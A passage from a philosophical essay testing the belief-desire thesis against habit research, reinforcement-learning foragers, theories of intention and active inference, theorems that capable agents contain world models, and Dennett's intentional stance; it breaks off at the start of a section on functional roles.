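After long training, rats often fail the devaluation test and keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the discovery. The usual explanation is that the lever and its surroundings have come to trigger pressing directly, as a habit.

Pressing for unwanted food is not optimal, but it was the best thing the same rat could do the day before, when it still wanted the food. If it would have pressed just as hard then for food that disgusted it, its desire for the food did not make it press. In that case, a habit produced the optimal behaviour, and the exclusion reading of the belief-desire thesis is false unless a habit is itself a belief or a desire.

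The effect is not universal. After at least 100 training sessions, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol when they had already had some, though some rats became more sensitive over time and others less. Dickinson argues that habits develop when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it gets, and that the amount of training doesn't matter in itself. On this view, an arrangement that keeps the connection weak can produce habits after little training. That fits the finding, reported by Pool, Gera and colleagues in *Determining the effects of training duration* (2022), that rats form habits sooner when rewards become available after a stretch of time than when they depend on the number of presses.

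### The two-step task

The most widely used test in people comes from Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. On each trial, a person first chooses between, say, left and right. Left leads to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a yellow one 30 per cent of the time, and right does the reverse. On the coloured screen, the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning on each screen drift slowly, between 25 and 75 per cent in the version that *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes, so people have to keep learning.

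Trials with an unusual transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose you go left, land on yellow against the odds, and win. A model-free learner becomes more likely to go left again, because going left was followed by a reward. A model-based learner works out that yellow is now promising and that going right is the better way to get there. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* predicts that only the reward affects whether a model-free learner repeats its first choice, whereas in a model-based learner the effect of the reward depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

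People's choices in the 2011 experiment showed both influences. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that many researchers had taken to signal only model-free learning, also showed both, in about the same proportions as the choices. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate model-free learner, and favoured a more integrated system.

This makes it hard to say that some of a person's choices come from a planner and others from a value table. The choices can also be misinterpreted. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers the possibility that someone who picks whole sequences of acts, such as "left, then the top picture", looks like a model-free learner without storing any action values. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that changes to the task can alter the pattern that each strategy predicts.

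In the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning did not make choices on this task more accurate. So doing well at the task is no evidence that people use a model of it, even if they do.

### Failures to produce habits in people

If people have habits like those of overtrained rats, more practice should make them less sensitive to what an outcome is worth. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported such an effect in 2009. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then had each person eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three went on pressing.

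De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by training and failed every time. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode and told the students, who no longer had any reason to press the pedal on that side. The students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing it. Two of the other attempts repeated Tricomi's task.

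Pool and colleagues repeated the experiment again in four laboratories, with more than 300 people. When they combined their results with those of the earlier studies, people cut back on the devalued snack with a standardised effect of 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference between these two effects could easily arise by chance.

They suspected that many participants, especially stressed ones, had formed habits within a day, so further training had nothing to add. Most people in both groups had barely changed how much they pressed, which supports this. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they won, so they could have been saving it for later, or pressing because they were bored.

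To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly cut back on the costly prize, including 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three. People with more training were, if anything, less habitual. The other 36 rated the costly prize as more pleasant than the 71 did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions.

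This is good evidence that researchers had mistaken some desires for habits. It doesn't account for everyone, since the correlation between people's ratings and their change in pressing was only 0.32, and it was weaker in the snack experiments. Being told that gold now loses you money may also make people stop and think more than a full stomach does.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and again found no habits. But when Nebe, Giesen and colleagues had 220 people practise a task for five days, the choices people had made more often in training became more likely and quicker. In other experiments cited by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people fell back on habits when they had to respond very fast, but the same people pursued their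 goals when they had longer. So people probably do form habits but can usually override them if they have time. The failures to find habits support the belief-desire thesis as an account of unhurried choices in the laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence about what someone does while driving a familiar route.

### Whether action values are beliefs about payoff

A defender of the thesis may say that the 4 in the value table is a belief that going left after red yields an average reward of 4. The learning rule supports this, because when the reward differs from the number, the rule changes the number to fit the reward, as one would expect of a state that should match the world. The machine's only desire would be for reward, which it would show by choosing the action with the larger number.

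About half of this is right. The 4 is an estimate, and experience can show that it is wrong. But unlike a belief about where food is, it can't serve many different goals. Suppose both machines now have to find the empty patch. The planner can use its 0.8 to work out that it should go right after red. The 4 doesn't help the other machine, because it could be 0.8 × 5 or 0.4 × 10, and those two chances call for opposite choices.

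The supposed desire for payoff is also not stored in the machine's memory. The only thing that corresponds to it is the machine's built-in tendency to choose the larger number, which is the disposition to maximise, as the example of the minimising planner showed. So if the 4 is a belief, a belief and a maximiser property together explain the machine's success. The exclusion reading is then correct only if the disposition itself counts as a desire.

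The policy learner avoids the objection. Any reward for going left, even a disappointing one, raises its probability of going left, so no level of payoff would make that probability accurate. A probability of 0.97 can't be false, even if it is a bad one to have. If it only makes the machine go left after red, then calling it a desire to go left after red would just rename the rule, though one could call it that, much as Papineau allowed that a rat might come to want to press a bar for its own sake. The policy learner is therefore a better counterexample to the exclusion reading than the value table is.

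### Representations that describe and direct

Each number in the value table could also be classified as a single state that is both a belief and a desire. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the best-known account of such states in 1995, calling them pushmi-pullyu representations after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is a honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan thought these states more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, because an animal can act on a pushmi-pullyu representation without first combining a fact with a goal.

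The idea also appears in moral philosophy. Hartner, in *From Desire to Subjective Value*, reports that some philosophers take moral beliefs to be also like desires, or "besires". On this view, someone who judges that stealing is wrong already has a motive not to steal, without needing a further desire.

Smith's proposal about direction of fit is a problem for such states only if they describe and direct with the same content, because a single state can't both disappear when perception contradicts that content, as a belief tends to, and persist, as a desire tends to. The bee's dance describes nectar as being in a certain place and directs other bees to fly there. If there is no nectar, the description is false, but the dance can still have directed the bees there.

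So merged states are possible, and the numbers in the value table fit that description fairly well. They represent what each act yields and lead the machine to choose the better one. A defender of the thesis could accept this and say that a state which is both a belief and a desire is no exception to it. But one of the main arguments for the thesis was that a successful system needs one state to track conditions and another to set the goal. If one state can do both, that argument doesn't show that a successful system has two kinds of state.

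### Preferences in place of desires

The planner stores a value for each food, which is a desire of a certain strength. It could instead store comparisons, such as a preference for the food on the right over the food on the left. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, asks whether preferences or desires are more fundamental in minds like ours. He finds that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency settles the question, but he gives some weight to the fact that preferences make certain observed patterns of decision easier to explain.

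Circular choices illustrate how such an argument could work. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no fixed set of values can reproduce the choices, because A would have to be worth more than itself. Three stored comparisons can reproduce them. But someone choosing among ten foods would have to store 45 comparisons, one for each pair, when ten values would be enough.

Comparisons alone are not enough for optimal behaviour. A forager that knows only that the food on the right is better can't work out what to do after red, when that food is also less likely to be there. It must also know how much better the food is, or have preferences between whole gambles, such as an 80 per cent chance of one food against a 20 per cent chance of the other. A preference between gambles already includes the probabilities, so a machine that stored it would be much closer to the value table than to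 the planner. And if each food has a fixed worth, choices that go in a circle can't all be optimal. Such choices may be evidence that people have preferences where the planner has worths, but not that preferences produce optimal behaviour.

### Intentions

Suppose the forager sees a red cue, but the cue disappears during a minute's wait at a gate. The planner can calculate at once that left is better and store "go left" until the gate opens. The stored instruction resembles an intention and is neither a probability nor a worth.

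In the 1980s Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a distinct kind of attitude, not reducible to beliefs and desires. An intention settles what to do, at least for the time being. Lumer (2005), in *Intentions Are Optimality Beliefs*, lists related objections to explanations that use only beliefs and desires: belief-desire pairs lack resoluteness, and they don't allow for choosing an act now and carrying it out later.

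Lumer agrees that people have intentions but argues that an intention is a belief that an act is the best of the options one has considered. People usually reach an intention by weighing advantages and disadvantages, and there is no visible gap between finishing the weighing and having the intention. If the weighing ends in a judgement that one act is best, that judgement can guide the act, so no further state is needed.

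An obvious objection is that people often believe one thing is best and do another. Lumer replies that such people hold two beliefs about what is best, by different standards, and that strong emotion can change which belief they act on. This is possible, but it risks making the theory untestable, since for any act one could suppose a standard by which the person thought it best.

Ties are a harder problem. If the food on the right were worth 20, going left after red would be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and going right 0.2 × 20 = 4. The planner would not believe that either was better, but it could still pick one and stick to it. Lumer considers two answers. Perhaps something in the mind picks between equally good options, in which case the intention includes more than the belief. Or perhaps people can't choose directly and have to use something like a coin, which makes following the coin the best option.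 He thinks the evidence supports the second answer, because people struggle with ties and use such devices. But before tossing a coin, one has to decide whether heads means left or right, which is another tie. The first answer is therefore more convincing, and it favours Bratman.

If Bratman is right, intentions help to cause what people do and are neither beliefs nor desires, so the exclusion reading is false for human beings. His view doesn't threaten the indispensability reading, since people normally form intentions from what they believe and want. On Lumer's view, all the states are beliefs and desires, but some of the beliefs motivate people to act, which makes them rather like besires.

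### Goals written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes both beliefs and desires with probabilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, explain that an agent's beliefs are probabilities for the hidden states of the world, which it revises as it makes observations. Its desires are "prior preferences", a second set of probabilities that are higher for the observations it wants to make. The agent chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, which is lower when an action is expected to bring about preferred observations and when it is expected to reduce uncertainty.

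One can translate the forager's worths into this form by making each probability proportional to exp(worth). The worths of 5, 10 and 0 for food on the left, food on the right and an empty patch become about 0.0067, 0.9933 and 0.00005. To compare acts after red, one averages the natural logarithms of these numbers, weighted by how likely each observation is:

- going left: 0.8 × (−5.01) + 0.2 × (−10.01) = −6.01
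- going right: 0.2 × (−0.01) + 0.8 × (−10.01) = −8.01

Left comes out ahead by 2, as in the original calculation, where the values were 4 and 2. The part of the formula that rewards reducing uncertainty makes no difference here, because looking in either patch would reveal the same amount about where the food is.

According to Wilson and colleagues, theorists disagree about whether this makes desires a kind of belief. Some hold that such a model contains only expectations, and others that it still needs states like desires. Wilson and colleagues take the second view, and the forager suggests that they are right. If 0.9933 were a belief about how often the machine will find the richer food, a few trips after red should lower it drastically, because the machine would find that food at most one time in five. But the number has to stay high despite the evidence, or the machine will stop pursuing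 the food. It behaves like a desire, and writing it as a probability changes only the notation. A system that revised its preferences to fit its observations would come to prefer whatever it usually got.

### Why separate states are efficient

Kim Sterelny and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that beliefs and desires evolved because they make behaviour flexible in ways that reflexes can't, which helps in complex environments. Schulz argues in *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) that an organism with enough reflexes can be just as flexible, but that beliefs and desires let it do the same things with much less cognitive work.

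With 100 cues and 100 combinations of worths, the planner needed 200 entries where the rule-follower needed 10,000 rules. In simpler environments the saving is smaller, and in the simplest there is none:

| Cues | Combinations of worths | Rules | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 100 |

Each further factor multiplies the number of rules but only adds to the number of separate entries, so the gap between them widens. If a gate with ten settings also affects which patch is better, the 100 rules in the third row become 1,000 and the 20 entries become 30.

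The difference matters even more for learning. If a new cue appears when there are ten combinations of worths, the rule-follower has to learn ten new rules, most of them by making mistakes. The planner has to learn only one probability, which it can learn under any combination and use under all the others. But the planner has to calculate every time it chooses, so an animal that must act fast has a reason to keep some habits as well.

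None of this supports the claim that only beliefs and desires could produce the behaviour, since Schulz's own starting point is that reflexes could produce it too. No real brain has room for billions of reflexes, but there are other ways to shorten a table. A machine that can detect what the foods are currently worth could use two rules. After red, it goes right if the food there is worth more than 4 times as much as the food on the left. After blue, the threshold is 0.43 times. These rules give the best choice for every combination of worths, including those where the value table failed, and the machine never works out an expected utility.

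However, its two numbers are the odds that the food is on the left. The 4 is 0.8 divided by 0.2, and the 0.43 is 0.3 divided by 0.7. Anyone who knew the rules could calculate the planner's probabilities from these odds, much as some theorems show that one can recover a model of the world from a sufficiently capable policy.

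## What competence proves about internal models

The last of those machines had only two rules, but the numbers in those rules were the odds of finding food. Perhaps any system that does well in enough different situations must contain accurate information about its environment in some form. If that information amounts to beliefs, competence alone would prove the belief half of the belief-desire thesis.

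### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at such a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that the two share a structure. As a corollary, they state that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be successful and efficient at survival. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper has over 1,700 citations, but people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

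Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. They count this mapping from states to responses as a model. The argument assumes that the system's state and the regulator's response together fix the outcome, and that a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator responded to the same state in different ways, the outcomes would either differ, which would make them less predictable, or be the same, which would make the variation unnecessary.

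By that standard, the rule-follower's two rules are a model, and so is the single rule "always go right". Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a definition this permissive covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that good performance requires one. The theorem's title also overstates its scope. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

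There are at least two ways to repair the theorem. One, given in johnswentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is to add an information bottleneck, under which the best and smallest regulator has to build a model. Suppose a forager watches the patches for a month and has to fit what it has seen into a small memory before it finds out what each food will be worth. The memory has no room for every observation, or for a rule covering every possible set of food values, so the forager's best option is to store the probabilities.

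Virgo and colleagues instead change what counts as a model. They define a good regulator as a machine that, from a suitable starting point, stays within a set of acceptable conditions forever. An observer can list the combinations of machine state and environment state that occur while it does so, and then treat each machine state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states listed with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the machine does and senses.

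Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, but a regulator's beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" can't change with new evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system. Like the earlier results about as-if agents, their theorem therefore can't show that beliefs cause a machine's success.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

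In 2025 Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt proved a much stronger theorem, about agents that accept instructions. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- Each act in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent has at least two acts and never chooses at random.
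- It accepts any goal made up of steps such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", including goals that offer a choice between sequences of steps. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with a δ of 0 is optimal.

If all this holds, anyone who can watch the agent's choices can work out a world model, a structure from which the effects of acts are predictable. For any act in any state, let P be the true probability that it leads to a particular next state. The estimate of P will be wrong by no more than

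√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here is the largest possible error when P is 0.8:

| Goal depth | Optimal agent (δ = 0) | At least half the best chance (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| 1,001 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent reveals a good deal about its environment if it can handle long goals. A nearly perfect agent reveals the environment's probabilities faster, because the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large.

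The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model, which in effect offers the agent bets. A more versatile forager, for example, might have two buttons. To win, it must either press the first button and then find food on at most k of its next 100 trips to the left after red, or press the second and find food on more than k of them. The observer makes this offer for every k from 0 to 100 and notes which button the forager presses.

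If the probability of finding food on each try is 0.8, an optimal forager presses the second button for every k up to 79, because the chance of finding food at most 79 times in 100 tries is only 0.44. At 80 that chance is 0.54, so the forager switches to the first button. The observer subtracts a half from 80, divides by 100 and gets 0.795. A less competent forager might switch too early or too late, so the possible error grows with δ. By repeating this for every state, act and result, the observer recovers the whole model without examining the forager's internals.

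Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 acts. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's last condition, but the procedure still worked fairly well. For agents with 500 steps of training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, the errors were 0.066 and 0.031.

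However, these agents had all learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model when there is one. The experiment did not test whether agents without an explicit model come to contain the same information.

### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents whose goals must all be met by their next act. Such an agent needs to know which act is most likely to achieve the goal, but not how likely that is. If all acts have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

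The theorem doesn't cover the original forager, which has one fixed goal and finishes each trip after a single act. Because its goal is fixed, nobody can offer it other bets. Given the foods' worths, its choices show only whether the chance of food on the left is above or below two thirds after each cue. The belief-desire thesis covers all optimal behaviour, including the forager's, so a theorem about agents with many goals that take several steps can't fully establish it.

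### Changed environments

Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, from 2024, is about agents that adapt to changes in the environment rather than to new goals. They proved that an agent that adapts well enough to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Suppose the cue turns red or blue at the same moment the food appears, and an experimenter then starts setting the cue by hand. If a hidden timer had been controlling both, the cue no longer predicts where the food will be. When the two cues were equally common, food was on the left 55 per cent of the time, so going left is worth 2.75 on average and going right 4.5. A forager that adapts correctly will therefore go right even after red. But if the cue determines where the food appears, the forager should still go left after red. The choice a correctly adapting forager makes after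 red therefore shows whether the cue determines the food's location.

Giving the forager new goals would not reveal this, because red and food on the left occur together in both cases as long as nobody interferes. So adapting to new environments requires knowledge that adapting to new goals does not. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that both theorems apply only to agents that never choose at random, and that both limit an agent's worst failure, not just its average one.

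### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see the state of their environment. If an agent chooses at random, its choices still reveal a world model as long as δ is below a half. At a half, the agent could toss a coin to pick a side of every bet. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, but its choices would reveal nothing.

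The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals are about the true states even when the agent cannot see them. A machine that sees nothing can succeed by pressing a button and then moving at random, since it will eventually make the required number of trips. Only its first choice takes any knowledge. As Cifuentes observes, such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. If slowness were penalised, the theorem might fail.

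Nayebi requires good average performance on a chosen set of bets, instead of good performance at every goal. Suppose that food is on the left with probability 0.8. A machine that always bets on the left wins 80 per cent of the time. One that bets the wrong way one time in five wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent less often. If the probability were 0.51, the same error rate would reduce its wins by less than 1 per cent. So good average performance rules out frequent mistakes on questions with a clear answer, but does little to limit mistakes on close calls.

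Nayebi also proves that even when an agent gets every simple bet right, its choices may not determine the probabilities. Telling 0.8 from 0.67 requires lotteries with known chances of winning, like the earlier drum of tickets. What competence proves about an agent depends on which tasks it is competent at, because an agent can perform well without tracking differences that never affect its performance.

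### Information in a policy and information that causes behaviour

Even where the theorem applies, a probability that an observer can recover need not be stored anywhere in the agent. Suppose two versatile foragers both take the 101 bets about going left after red. One is a planner that stores the probability 0.8 and works out each answer from it. The other is a rule-follower that stores a list of 101 answers, with "second button" for bets 0 to 79 and "first button" for bets 80 to 100. The observer recovers 0.795 from both sets of answers.

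An engineer could tell the planner and the list apart by changing what is inside them. If she changes the planner's recorded probability from 0.8 to 0.3, it will switch buttons at 30 instead of 80, because that one record helps to cause all its answers. To get the same result from the list, she has to change 50 separate entries, each of which affects only one bet. The list contains the information that the probability is about 0.8, but no state of the machine stands for 0.8 and guides its behaviour.

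Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only that the policy encodes a model, and not that the agent uses the model to plan or anything deeper about what the agent knows. Their result therefore does not establish the belief-desire thesis, which is about the states that cause behaviour.

A defender of the thesis can reply that no real machine could work from such a list. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). An agent that handles them all has to compress its answers, and storing probabilities does this efficiently. This is a good reply for agents that really can pursue every goal, but it relies on limited memory, which the theorem doesn't assume, and the proof uses only a small fraction of the goals. For 100 trips, 101 bets are enough to recover each probability, and a list of 101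 answers is easy to store. Compression also doesn't have to produce separate beliefs. The threshold rules at the end of the previous section were compact, and each of their numbers combined the probabilities for both patches.

Another of Nayebi's results comes closer to identifying causes. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but one bet is clearly better after the first history and the opposite bet is clearly better after the second. If an agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet in the same way after both, so it will often be wrong. An agent that does well enough must therefore have a memory that is in different states after the two histories.

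The same reasoning applies when the cue disappears while the forager waits at the gate. If its internal state were the same after red and after blue, it could do no better than always go right and earn 4.5 per trial. To earn 5.5, it needs some internal difference that lasts until the gate opens and helps cause what it does next. Here competence at a single fixed goal does prove that there is a causally active state. But the forager would perform the same whether that state was a record that the cue was red, which resembles a belief, or the stored instruction "go left", which resembles an intention.

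### Goals that come from outside

We can learn much less about desire than about belief from the theorems, because they treat the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their problem with two others. Planning works out the policy from the environment and the goal. Inferring what an agent wants works out the goal from the environment and the policy. Their procedure works out the environment from the goal and the policy. Someone who has only the policy lacks both the environment and the goal, much like Papineau's problem of one equation with two unknowns.

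In the betting example, the observer tells the forager what counts as winning. The forager tries to find food on one occasion and to avoid finding it on another. We would not infer from this that it wants food or empty patches. The theorem requires only that it be disposed to succeed at whatever goal it receives, even if one could describe this as wanting to do as instructed.

That disposition is a maximiser property, and the theorem shows that no agent can have it unless its policy contains information that resembles a set of beliefs. For agents of this kind, the disposition and the information are therefore not competing explanations. This gives some support to the indispensability reading of the thesis, but only for belief, and only if information in a policy counts as belief.

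Such information also differs from ordinary beliefs, which can be badly wrong. It has to be nearly true, because the procedure recovers the actual probabilities. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent only has to do well by the standards of its own model, and the same procedure recovers that model whether or not it is accurate. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving it.

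### Intention defined by behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, prove a result that involves utility as well as belief. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, rather than the plans for the future that Bratman discussed. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

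By this definition, the planner goes left after red to get the food. Going left is worth 4. Suppose someone guarantees that whenever there is food on the left, the planner will receive it even if it goes right. Going right is now worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the planner no longer has a reason to go left. The planner also leaves tracks on the left, but these are a side effect. If someone guaranteed that the tracks would appear there anyway, going right would still be worth only 2, so the planner would still go left.

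This version of the definition uses the agent's own utilities and its own beliefs about what causes what. The behavioural version uses neither. An observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions:

- The agent maximises its expected utility after every possible change to the environment.
- It departs from an alternative policy only when doing so brings strictly more utility.

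The proof starts from the fact that fixing an outcome the agent's policy already produces doesn't change how good that policy is. So if the agent switches, the alternative must now be at least as good, as the first definition requires. Conversely, if fixing the outcome makes the alternative better, an optimal agent has to switch. If it makes the two equally good, the second assumption ensures that the agent switches.

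Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end even when other researchers put the coin right in front of them. According to the test, these agents had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in various places did change course. The test therefore distinguished two groups that had looked equally successful during training.

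But the proof assumes an agent that already has utilities and a causal model and uses them perfectly. It shows how an observer can detect such an agent's intentions, not whether a given machine has any. The value table and the rule-follower forage as well as the planner in ordinary conditions, but they fail the test because both would keep going left after someone guaranteed the food. A builder could make the rule-follower pass by adding one rule, "red and food guaranteed, right". Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under the behavioural definition, almost anything that adapts can count as having intentions.

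## When an internal state counts as a belief or a desire

Behavioural definitions of belief and desire are about as easy to satisfy as the behavioural definition of intention. If they are right, any system that reliably maximises utility may already have beliefs and desires. The belief-desire thesis and its rival would then have the same implications for every machine, whereas under stricter definitions their implications still differ.

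### Dispositions to act

Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions show how the distinction between having beliefs and desires and having the properties of a utility maximiser could disappear. He defines belief and desire as dispositions to act. A person desires something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if it and their other beliefs were true.

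Now take any machine that is disposed to maximise expected utility by some set of probabilities and utilities:

1. It is disposed to choose whichever act would do best, by those utilities, if the world were as the probabilities describe it.
2. Its acts would therefore tend to bring about outcomes of high utility if the probabilities were accurate.
3. By Stalnaker's definitions, anything with that disposition desires those outcomes and has the beliefs that the probabilities express.

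So a maximiser without beliefs and desires is impossible. Even the rule-follower wants food and, after red, believes there is some on the left. The planner and the value table make the same choices, so they count as having the same beliefs and desires. Stalnaker would accept this, since according to Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, he thinks two agents can share beliefs even if they represent them in radically different forms.

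If beliefs and desires are just the disposition to maximise utility, the belief-desire thesis holds only in a rather trivial sense, because beliefs and desires then explain behaviour no better than the disposition does.

The definitions are also only half of Stalnaker's account. Stanley describes a further condition, that a belief must indicate its content, roughly as a tree's rings indicate its age. Under optimal conditions, a person is in the state only if its content is true, and is in it because the content, or something that entails it, is true. This rules out reading a forager as wanting empty patches and believing, after a red cue, that the left one is empty, since red cues don't indicate that the left patch is empty. But it also weakens the argument above, because a machine might maximise by luck, with states that no fact about the food ever caused, and so have the disposition without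 the beliefs. The rule-follower is a borderline case. Red puts it into its "go left" state, but food is then on the left only 80 per cent of the time, so the state indicates food there only if "optimal conditions" excludes the other 20 per cent. Otherwise it indicates only a red cue.

Ignoring the form of beliefs causes a problem for Stalnaker. He identifies the content of a belief with a set of possible worlds, and every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds. As Stanley points out, it follows that there is only one mathematical truth and that everybody knows it. The planner differs most clearly from the rule-follower in having to calculate that 0.8 × 5 is 4, but on Stalnaker's view this calculation can't change what the planner believes.

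### Ascription that improves prediction

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what someone believes. His interpreter works out people's beliefs together with the meanings of their words, so the foragers, which have no words, would give the interpreter little evidence. Daniel Dennett's version is easier to apply to the foragers.

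Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as rational, ask what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

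Dennett does not count a system as having beliefs and desires if ascribing them adds no predictive power. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

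Ascribing beliefs and desires therefore has to improve our predictions. This doesn't happen with the rule-follower, since two rules already predict everything the machine does. With the value table, it sometimes makes our predictions worse, because it leads us to expect a switch when a food changes in worth, and the switch doesn't come. It does help with the planner, because we can predict its choices under every combination of worths from a few probabilities and worths. However, an engineer who knows the design could predict the same choices without mentioning beliefs, using the design-stance description "it multiplies the probabilities by the worths and takes the larger result."

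Dennett considers this worry as it applies to people. He imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do by tracking particles, including every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors. If they never took the intentional stance, they would fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett regards this pattern as objective, whether or not anyone notices it. His answer is convincing for stockbrokers, but it is weaker for the foragers. The pattern they share is just as objective, but an observer who overlooked it would miss very little.

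Dennett accepts that the difference is one of degree. He is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but then denies them most of their content. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Suppose we give it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another use for the device and brings its states closer to being beliefs about the temperature of a room. The planner is nearer the thermostat's end of this scale, because with other sensors it could use the same 0.8 to choose between bus routes.

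*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a LessWrong post, defended Dennett's view of agency. In response, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem. Even if the intentional stance has predicted a system well so far, that doesn't explain why it should keep doing so in new conditions. The ascription to the value table, for example, works only until a food changes in worth. jbkjr replied that we can require an ascription to hold in new conditions too, but conceded that finding such an ascription takes assumptions about the system's internal workings. An interpreter therefore has to look inside the system to know which ascriptions to trust.

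Dennett separates two claims. The first is that people's behaviour has a pattern that can be described in terms of belief and desire, which he thinks is beyond doubt. The second is that a matching pattern in their brains produces that behaviour, which he thinks is plausible but unproven. The belief-desire thesis is about internal states, so it depends on the second claim. By Dennett's standard, a person could be a true believer with no internal state that matched any particular belief.

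### Functional roles

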